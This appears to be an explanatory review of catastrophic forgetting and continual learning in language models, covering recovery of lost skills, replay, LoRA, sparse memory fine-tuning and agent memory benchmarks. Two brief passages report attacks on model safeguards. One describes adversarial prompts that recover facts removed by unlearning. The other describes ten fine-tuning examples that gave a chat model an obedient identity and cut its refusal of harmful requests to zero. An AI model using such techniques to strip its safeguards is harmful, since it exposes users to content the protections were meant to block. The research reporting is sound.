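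The "implicit inference" of the title is the model's guess about which task a prompt calls for. Fine-tuning can bias this guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt fits an old task 10 times better than the new one, but fine-tuning has made the model favour the new task by 50 to 1. The odds are then 5 to 1 for the new task, and the model performs the wrong one. Rewording the prompt so that it fits the old task 500 times better than the new one makes the odds 10 to 1 for the old task, although the model's skill at both is unchanged.

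Prompts can also bring back facts that developers have tried to remove through a process called unlearning. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts had recovered such facts. Their paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), tested a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 on a standard measure of forgetting. Under eight sets of adversarial prompts, however, 72.8% to 84.3% of the answers leaked targeted information, not far below the 87.5% for the unprotected model. A second language model scored the answers for leaks, and any score above 0.2 counted, so some leaks may have been partial. The study is only indirect evidence about accidental forgetting, since these methods set out to suppress particular facts.

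### Retraining on half of the old task

Brief retraining is a less reliable test, because it may teach the skill again instead of uncovering it. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues similarly criticize some tests of unlearning for adding substantial new information to the model.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided the problem by retraining on one half of the old task and testing on the other. They trained a language model from scratch on details about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

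The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training and retrained each copy with a single pass through half of the old questions. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so this retraining could restore a copy's ability to answer but could not teach it the answers to the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% of that other half right. Copies from the end of training got 96%, compared with about 20% for the model without retraining, so nearly all of the facts had survived.

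Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity, and the share of harmful requests it resisted dropped from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised that share to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence of a hidden skill, because ten examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse.

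### How training can hide many facts at once

The old and new questions about invented people had the same form, so it is unclear what alignment the model lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mechanism. The researchers trained a network on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of the possible answers. Then they trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the network had learned the new ones, partly returned as it learned them, and later declined slowly. The network never saw A's facts again, so those that returned must have survived the collapse.

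A language model gives every possible answer a score and favours the highest. Palit and colleagues split the change in an old fact's scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

change in scores = c + v

Here c is the average change over all of A's facts of the same type, such as hometowns, and v is the remainder specific to one fact.

For example, suppose the network scores cities as possible hometowns. It gives Boston 5 and Denver 2 for one person, the reverse for another, and Lyon 1 for both. Training on new people, all from French cities, then adds 6 to Lyon's score for everyone. Lyon now has the highest score, 7, so both answers are wrong. But Boston and Denver are still in the right order for each person, so subtracting 6 from Lyon's score corrects both answers. If training had instead lowered Boston's score from 5 to 1 for the first person only, nobody could undo the damage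 without knowing that person's hometown or the old score.

When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, c, from the trained network's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shared shift had therefore hidden the facts, while the fact-specific changes gradually erased them. The shift partly reverses with further training. The network rescales its internal activity to a fixed size, so a large shared component leaves less room for the details of each fact. Once the network has learned the details of the new facts, the shared component interferes with those too, and further training reduces it.

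The same collapse and recovery occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when the new facts paired invented people with random employers and places. When the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers, the old facts did not recover on their own. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful.

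The researchers then took the total change in each weight matrix since fine-tuning began and removed its strongest single direction. This restored most of the hidden facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned these, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones. The experiment used only one pretrained model, and the researchers chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones, a choice that makes a shared shift more likely.

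### When hidden skills start to disappear

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long a skill remains recoverable after a model stops showing it. They trained a small transformer on English and French text and then on English alone. Well before the 100th step of English-only training, the model had stopped writing French. Until about that step, its internal activity still differed between real French sentences and the same words in random order, and adding French back to the training data restored the language immediately. After that, the difference faded and the model relearned French much less well.

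In experiments with an artificial grammar, the two losses depended differently on the learning rate, η. If training keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel and the distance is only about η√t. Moving a distance d therefore takes

d/η steps under a steady push, and (d/η)² steps under random ones

Luo, Lee and colleagues found that the time until the model stopped using the old rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until its internal representations of them broke down was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. If the learning rate is ten times lower, the first takes ten times longer and the second a hundred times longer. So the training objective suppresses the behaviour, while the erasure is a by-product of noise in the updates. This may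 partly explain why Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates preserved more general ability for the same progress on a new task.

It is unclear how long the hidden stage lasts in large models. Luo, Lee and colleagues studied code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and saw a similar separation only in some cases.

### How fast a model relearns

Another measure is savings, the time a person saves when relearning forgotten material compared with learning it for the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described it in 1885. Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found savings in small neural networks in 1989, the same year as McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment.

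Savings in relearning are evidence of hidden knowledge only if they exceed what the test score would predict. In the two-weight network described earlier, the answer on task A drops from 1 to 0.5 after training on B. With a step size of 0.1, relearning A to within 0.1 of the target takes 16 steps, compared with 22 from scratch. These savings are not evidence of hidden knowledge, because they arise only from the network starting closer to the target.

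Zhou (2026) tried to rule out such explanations in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. Zhou taught invented facts to a language model with 1.5 billion weights. In a control version, the model saw the same names, answers and sentence patterns, but never the fact itself. In a third version, it learned a wrong answer. All versions then trained on the same stream of new facts. The model was faster to relearn facts it had once known than to learn the control facts, and Zhou estimates that earlier learning reduced the updates needed by about 18%. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage.

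The forgetting in this experiment was only partial, so the once-known facts still had a head start. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this head start. Zhou also tried to force complete forgetting, but the methods that came close wrecked the model.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete loss in a speech recognition experiment modelled on children who lose their first language after adoption abroad. In one example, the researchers trained a network on German and then only on French. After 4,000 updates on French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word was 25.9%, about the same as when the audio was scrambled (25.4%). When they retrained it on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks with no earlier training in German. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had started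 with English, so the advantage did not come just from having learned an earlier language.

Most of this advantage came from the network's earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. The network still needed about 86% of the training that a network new to German needed, which suggests that most of its German was gone. If the German had only become hard to reach, relearning it should have been much faster.

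Knowledge can also remain in a model's probabilities after it stops affecting the model's answers. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion parameters 20 invented facts, one after another, by training it repeatedly on a statement of each. Afterwards, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. But for facts on which it failed every question, the model kept a median of 69% of the log-probability increase that training had given the original statement. Some of that may come from greater familiarity with statements of this kind, so the 69% is not a measure of how much knowledge the model kept.

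### Repairing the weights afterwards

Several methods recover lost abilities without the original training data. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with the original and break the change in each weight matrix into directions of different strengths. They keep the strong directions and discard the weak ones, which they regard as accumulated noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength.

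They tested this on 14 fine-tuned models, made from two originals with 3 and 4 billion weights. Across nine tests per model, fine-tuning had lowered 30 scores by at least 3 points. The repair recovered 80.9% of the lost points on average, and the models kept 97.3% of their accuracy on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for. In the worst case, training on medical questions had reduced a model's score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, raising the score to about 82%.

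However, this method needs a copy of the original model, which still has every lost skill. Simply averaging the original and fine-tuned weights reversed 76.3% of the damage, though it kept fewer of the improvements that fine-tuning had made on other tests. The results show that developers can undo much of the damage without removing the new skill, but they don't show that the fine-tuned weights alone still contained the old skills.

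Abro and Tahir also remove nearly the opposite part of the change to the one Palit and colleagues remove. One repair discards the weak directions and the other discards the strongest, yet both restore old abilities. They may be fixing different damage, with the strongest direction carrying a sudden shift towards new answers and the weak ones carrying noise that builds up over time. If so, no single edit will reverse all forgetting.

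Tang and colleagues used HyperRepair to bring models back to 93.4% of the original general score without changing the fine-tuned weights. The method adds a small network that corrects the model's internal activity just before the output, and a gate meant to switch the correction off for prompts from the specialised field. A second network generates this repair by using the differences between the model's activity and the original's on 150 general prompts. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their specialised score.

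These models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, so their original weights were intact and the added weights had only interfered with them. The repair system also learned from labelled examples of general tasks, so it may have added some ability of its own. But each repair network is only about 0.13% of the model's size, so it is unlikely to have supplied most of the recovered knowledge.

However, forgetting can be hard to reverse even when researchers know where it began. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in its experiments to output embeddings, the weights that set the score of each word or word fragment. Holding the most affected embeddings fixed during training prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, but repairing them afterwards reversed less than 5%. Perhaps the rest of the network had adapted to the altered embeddings by then,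 so the old values no longer fitted. A repair that changed more of the network might have worked better.

### Is "overwriting" the right word?

Training replaces the old values of a network's weights, but the skill that depended on them may survive. Sudden losses early in fine-tuning look largely reversible, especially when they affect many facts or a whole type of behaviour at once, so "suppression" describes them better than "overwriting". Slower losses that build up over long training look much harder to reverse. "Erosion" fits better where random changes gradually degrade a skill, because nothing in particular has replaced it. "Overwriting" suits cases in which new data pull an old fact towards a different answer. Palit and colleagues found this in a simplified model, where old facts drifted towards the answers of the most similar new ones.

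The test scores in McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment could not show whether the old learning was erased or only hard to reach, because a score of zero does not measure how much of it is left in the weights. Even if a skill is only suppressed, people using the model go without it until somebody notices the loss and repairs it.

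## What reduces forgetting during fine-tuning?

Developers can prevent much of the forgetting, and the best-tested way is still replay, which mixes old training data in with the new. Other methods restrict how the weights change or train the model on its own answers, which helps when the old data are unavailable.

### How little old data is enough

For InstructGPT, OpenAI replayed eight pretraining examples for every new answer. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found that a far smaller share of pretraining data can reduce forgetting. They pretrained language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 other kinds of text, such as emails and mathematics problems. They took between 0% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples from the old web text, and measured forgetting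 by the rise in the model's loss on such text.

With 1% replay, that loss rose much less, and the models learned the new text about as well as before. One run used only about 600,000 tokens of old text. Across all 1,500 runs, a single formula predicted the damage closely:

rise in loss on old text = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)·N)^α + E

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of fine-tuning tokens and p the share of old text. The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted for each kind of new text. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For mathematics problems B is 9,135, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model 92 times larger and removes about 96% of the first term. For Wikipedia, which resembles the web text more closely, B is 287 and 1% replay removes about half. The last term, E, stays at about 0.05 regardless of p.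 Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended with.

The 1% figure is therefore a rule of thumb that can fail. When Han and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on Korean text, 1% replay removed only 38.4% of the forgetting. Loss on web text is also a coarse measure that could miss damage to a particular skill.

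### When the old data are unavailable

Companies seldom release their pretraining data, so people who fine-tune an open model usually cannot replay it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead used text sampled from a frozen copy of the original model, because a language model learns to produce text like its training data. During fine-tuning, a penalty kept the new model's predictions on this text close to the copy's.

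The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

where p is the original model's distribution and q the new one's. Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. If fine-tuning leaves these unchanged, the divergence is 0. If it makes them equal, the divergence is 0.8·log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it reverses them, the divergence is about 0.83.

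Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The model had already been trained to answer users, so it was unclear what prompt to use to generate text for replay. They gave it only the marker that begins a document, and its output included a medical abstract, an article about Cinderella and some Python code. With the penalty applied to such text, the model learned Verilog with almost no loss on three tests of science and general knowledge. Real text from another model's pretraining set worked equally well with the same penalty. But when the model was trained to predict that text instead, it forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because it had to learn the new text as well as Verilog.

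Generated replay did poorly on photographs in the 2010s, when it needed a separate network to imitate the old images. A language model can generate the replay text itself. However, only the Verilog test used a model of this size, and most of the other tests used models with at most 46 million weights.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on answers from an outside source, such as a stronger model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct answers. Neither method used replay. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can.

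Researchers tried dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best results at equal accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics. The model's internal activity on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs also changed less after reinforcement learning, with a similarity score of 0.94 compared with 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means no change.

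To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to sort digits into even and odd and to recognise clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so the network could solve the digit task in many ways. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the original and new networks, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The amount the weights changed accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and for 58% when the changes were weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

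It is odd that a measurement on the new task predicts damage to old ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for it. But they tested the idea directly by working out which correct digit labels were closest to the network's original predictions and using those for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on the data rather than the algorithm.

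On-policy data stay close to the original model because the model wrote them. Suppose it gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, one correct answer 45% of the time and a different correct answer 5% of the time. Rewarding whatever is correct pushes it towards 90% and 10%, which preserves its preference between the two. A supervised data set might contain only the rarer answer, and copying it would reverse that preference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence. (The proof uses the divergence with p and q swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.)

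On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. InstructGPT lost some of its skill during reinforcement learning, and Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between the two methods in released models. That evidence is less controlled, but it suggests that other training choices can outweigh the benefit of on-policy training. Reinforcement learning also requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, so it is a poor way to teach a fact the model would never guess, such as someone's birthday.

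### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA restricts what fine-tuning can change by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A typical weight matrix in a model with 7 billion weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to this matrix as the product of a 4,096-by-r matrix and an r-by-4,096 matrix, where r is called the rank. With a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in the full matrix, and the change can act in only 16 directions.

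Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on three older tests of common sense and school science. LoRA with a rank of 256 scored about 4 points lower on the programming problems, at 22.4%, and about 7 points higher on the older tests, at 61.7%.

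LoRA's trade-off between learning and forgetting was much worse on mathematical web pages. Its best score on school mathematics problems was 20.3%, against 29.3% for full fine-tuning, and both models scored about 61% on the older tests. On smaller sets of programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes made by full fine-tuning have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA's usual rank, which may explain why LoRA learns less from large data sets.

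Later comparisons differ on how well LoRA reduces forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both fitted the new data equally well. However, LoRA caused more forgetting at high learning rates. In one experiment by Marek and colleagues, the model trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more.

LoRA may reduce forgetting partly because it normally leaves the output layer frozen. When Han and colleagues trained that layer as well, at the high learning rate that suits LoRA, forgetting rose 23-fold. Developers can also combine LoRA with an older idea. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added a penalty much like EWC's to the LoRA weights, which improved performance on the old tasks by roughly 4 percentage points.

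### Updating a few memory slots

LoRA trains few numbers, but they affect every input. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead changed weights that most inputs never use. Their model, with 1.3 billion weights, had a memory layer in place of one ordinary layer. This layer had a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, it found the few dozen keys that best matched the model's internal activity and added up their values.

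Training every slot that a new fact touched still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot by

(its share of all lookups in this batch) × log( 1,001 / (number of background batches that used it + 1) )

where the background was 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. A slot that appears in all 1,000 scores zero, however heavily the new fact uses it. One that accounts for 1% of the lookups and appears in only nine background batches scores about 0.046. They updated the 500 highest-scoring slots and left everything else unchanged.

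"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" compared three ways of teaching a model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. The model's score on a separate set of general knowledge questions dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the advantage came from using plain gradient descent, which suited the memory slots better than the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates). But sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser.

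The main drawback is that few models have memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to an ordinary Qwen model with half a billion weights by replacing three of its layers. The change damaged the model, so they had to train the new layers on at least 10,000 general conversations before it could learn anything else. The model then learned new facts with little forgetting. But their comparison with full fine-tuning is weak, because the fully fine-tuned model hardly learned the facts in the time they allowed.

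### Slowing down when the loss is high

A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that training then takes proportionally longer to reach the same loss. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose going slowly only when it matters. They prove, for plain gradient descent, that the forgetting from one small step is at most roughly proportional to

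η · √L

where η is the learning rate and L the current loss on the new data. The reason is that a high loss allows a large gradient, and a large gradient can move the model a long way. Their method, FINCH, sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L. As the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, for example, its square root falls from 2 to 0.5 and the learning rate quadruples, up to a fixed maximum. Most schedules do the opposite for much of training, lowering the rate as the model improves.

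The table shows results for one of the three tasks, learning facts about 200 invented authors. The "old tests" columns give the average change, in percentage points, on four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Old tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
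| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% across all three tasks and both models. That figure adds up average changes, so gains on one test can offset losses on another. With FINCH, the Llama model, for instance, lost 4.2 points on a test of common sense and gained 2.2 on a similar one. The Qwen model's confidence in its answers also matched its accuracy less closely after FINCH, though the decline was smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

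### Words that the new data leave out

Han and colleagues' remedy is meant for new data with a very different vocabulary. It acts on the output embeddings, which set each token's score. Training raises the score of the token that comes next and slightly lowers all the others. If a model trains on Korean text, most English tokens never come next, so every example lowers their scores.

These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, enlarges them. It changes each weight by

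η · m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, √v its typical size, and ε a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient always points the same way, m and √v are about equal, so even a very small gradient produces nearly a full step. With a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the weight moves at 83% of the full rate. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone, which cuts this to 0.05%. Tokens that do occur in the new text have larger gradients, so the change slows them far less.

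They tested the change on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, training each on 40 million tokens of Korean. In seven of them, the change prevented 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well on average. The eighth and smallest model broke down at its usual learning rate with or without the change. In two of six repeated runs with a 410-million-weight model, the change prevented little forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

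Developers can estimate beforehand whether the optimiser change will help by measuring what share of the tokens in ordinary text are rare in the new data. For two of the models, the share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. When the new data were English instructions, the optimiser change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, because most of the damage was in other layers. The optimiser change also combines well with replay. In the model where 1% replay had removed 38.4% of the forgetting, the optimiser change removed 42.9%, and using both removed 74.4%.

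### Costs and long sequences

Most of these methods have been through only one round of fine-tuning, although a model in use for years might need hundreds.

| Method | Main cost | Longest sequence tested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of old data | Access to the data | 11 tasks |
| Self-generated replay | Writing the text and running a frozen copy of the model | 4 toy tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | Many attempts per question (64 in *RL's Razor*) and a way to mark them | 1 new task |
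| LoRA | Often less learning, though it saves computer memory | 1,000 facts, with heavy forgetting |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A model with memory layers | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 passages |
| FINCH | Tuning the learning rate's scale | 1 new task |
| Larger ε in the output layer | Almost none | 1 new body of text |

The table slightly understates how well reinforcement learning limits forgetting, since in the study described earlier, agents trained with it on five environments, one after another, mostly retained what they had learned. The table may overstate how well sparse memory fine-tuning does, because that method was tested on 1,000 trivia facts, a long series of updates but all of one kind.

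The 11-task test comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained models with LoRA on news classification, reading comprehension, science questions and several levels of mathematics. In one model, replaying old examples at regular intervals raised the final score on school mathematics problems from 52.0% to 63.8%, while scores on two other tasks fell by about a point. They also developed a schedule, based on human memory, that replays an example more often if the model seems likely to have forgotten it and gradually lengthens the gaps between replays. On a shorter sequence of three tasks, a Qwen model averaged 52.1% without replay, 52.8% with regular replay and 54.5% with this schedule. Lin and colleagues still object, much as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did, that the amount of material to replay keeps growing.

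A long sequence can also use up a network's capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two small models on English and some Spanish, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with self-generated replay. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing any English. The heavily trained one had no spare capacity, so it lost some English with every gain in Spanish, and changing the strength of the replay penalty only shifted the balance between the two. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. Once a model has no spare capacity, they have to accept some forgetting or move to a larger network.

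## Can a model keep learning after it is deployed?

Using a released model does not normally change its weights, which stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model. DARPA's Siegelmann complained about this in 2017, and it is still true of models that learn many skills through joint training before release.

Forgetting is one reason to keep the weights fixed. A model that trained on conversations sequentially, whatever their topics, would risk losing earlier skills, as it would with narrow fine-tuning. Users also share the same weights, so one person's corrections or mistakes would affect everyone.

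### The debate since 2025

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the lack of continual learning was the main thing keeping language models from doing ordinary jobs. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools with them for his own show, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work 5 out of 10. It bothered him more that the rating never rose. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, whereas a model began every session at the same level. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student at the first mistake and giving the next one longer written instructions.

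Patel thought there was about an even chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He therefore doubted that AI would transform the economy within a few years, but he expected a sudden change once it could learn this way. Copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs, so one system would in effect learn every job at once. It might then become superintelligent fairly quickly, without further advances in algorithms.

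In a reply to the essay, a writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, gave even odds of such learning by the end of 2028, because AI that programs better than people would speed up the research. In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly agreed with Patel's dates but thought AI systems learn differently from people only in degree. He argued that people at work notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can do the same. He thought AI systems were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He also thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's podcasting problem, but that no company had yet made this easy.

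In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were building one skill after another into their models during training, which he thought would be pointless if a human-like learner were close. This is some evidence of what the companies expected. But training in these skills would also make sense for a company that expected such a learner in several years, since a skill trained once serves every copy of the model in the meantime.

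In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz asked Demis Hassabis at Davos in early 2026 about the problem of getting models to keep learning after deployment. Hassabis replied that it "has not been cracked yet". Google had just released a feature that gives its assistant access to a user's own data, but he wanted the model itself to change over time. DeepMind had achieved this in games with AlphaZero, but he did not know whether the same techniques would work in the real world.

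Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. According to the overview of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind a training method called continual backpropagation. He founded Oak Lab with Javed, his former student, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. If they are right, even an enormous model with fixed weights would fall behind.

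### What a model with fixed weights can carry forward

A long context is the simplest substitute for learning after deployment. Patel found that a model co-writing an essay with him gave good suggestions once it had seen him rewrite a few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended. Software can extend a session by replacing older text with a summary, a step called compaction, but the summary may omit something important. Patel described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undoing a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

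Delaying compaction to keep more of the original text does not always help, either. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which models play a board game repeatedly. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

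Written notes last longer. An agent can save them to files, or a program can store records of past work and retrieve those that seem relevant. *MUSE* (2026) tested this with scientific programming. An agent without notes solved 44.3% of 140 problems. With notes compiled from different problems it solved 62.1%, not far below the 66.4% it reached with notes from the 140 problems themselves. So notes can transfer skill between related tasks, but only the part of a skill that somebody can put into words or code. Patel's saxophone example illustrated this limit.

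Notes can also interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction learned from one kind of programming repair could harm performance on others. When the agent retrieved only notes from the same kind of task, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In further trials with the tasks in random order, separate notes scored 0.063 higher than a shared notebook and 0.055 higher than notes that were never updated, so updating a shared notebook was slightly worse than not updating at all. Separating the notes probably also prevents lessons from one kind of task from helping with another, as happens in networks with separate weights for each task.

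Similar facts are especially difficult, as they were for the people and networks that learned two lists of word pairs. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports that simple retrieval answered 67.9% of questions correctly when similar facts competed. Even a reference system given clean evidence reached only 89.3%, though there were just 56 such questions. Tidying the notes may not solve the problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated rewriting by a language model first makes notes more useful and then less so, and that keeping the raw records can work about as well.

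Periodic retraining is the only one of these substitutes that puts new knowledge into the weights. The developer still has the old data and can mix it in, so retraining need not cause much forgetting. Retraining also happens often. Last Week in AI (2026) described a run of releases in September 2026 that included Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about a week after GPT-6 Sol. New version numbers do not show how much new training took place, though, and lower prices were a main selling point. The developer also chooses what the model learns for all users, so a correction from one user may never get into the weights.

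### Do agents improve with experience?

A high score on a series of tasks does not show learning, because a capable model may do well on every task from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting afresh on every problem. They define the normalised gain as

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

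If a system scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.6, or 25%.

The benchmark has six series of problems, each with hidden regularities that a system can discover only by working through the problems. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works out these conventions early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

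| What the system keeps | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| One long session with compaction (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Retrieved records (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| A "playbook" updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
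| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

The best system thus captured about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context beats dedicated memory systems. This conclusion is too strong for GPT-5.4, which did equally well with retrieval. The margins of error are also wide (9.1 points either way for GPT-5.4 with full context). The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different figures, including a gain of 15.6% instead of 7.8% for GPT-5.4 with notes. The leaderboard has no models newer than spring 2026, and Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights.

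They also split the gain into stability, measured on the first problem after the environment changes, and plasticity, measured on the problems that follow. Sonnet with notes was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Sonnet with its full context adapted quickly, and GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no stability. The old trade-off between stability and plasticity therefore appears even when no weights change.

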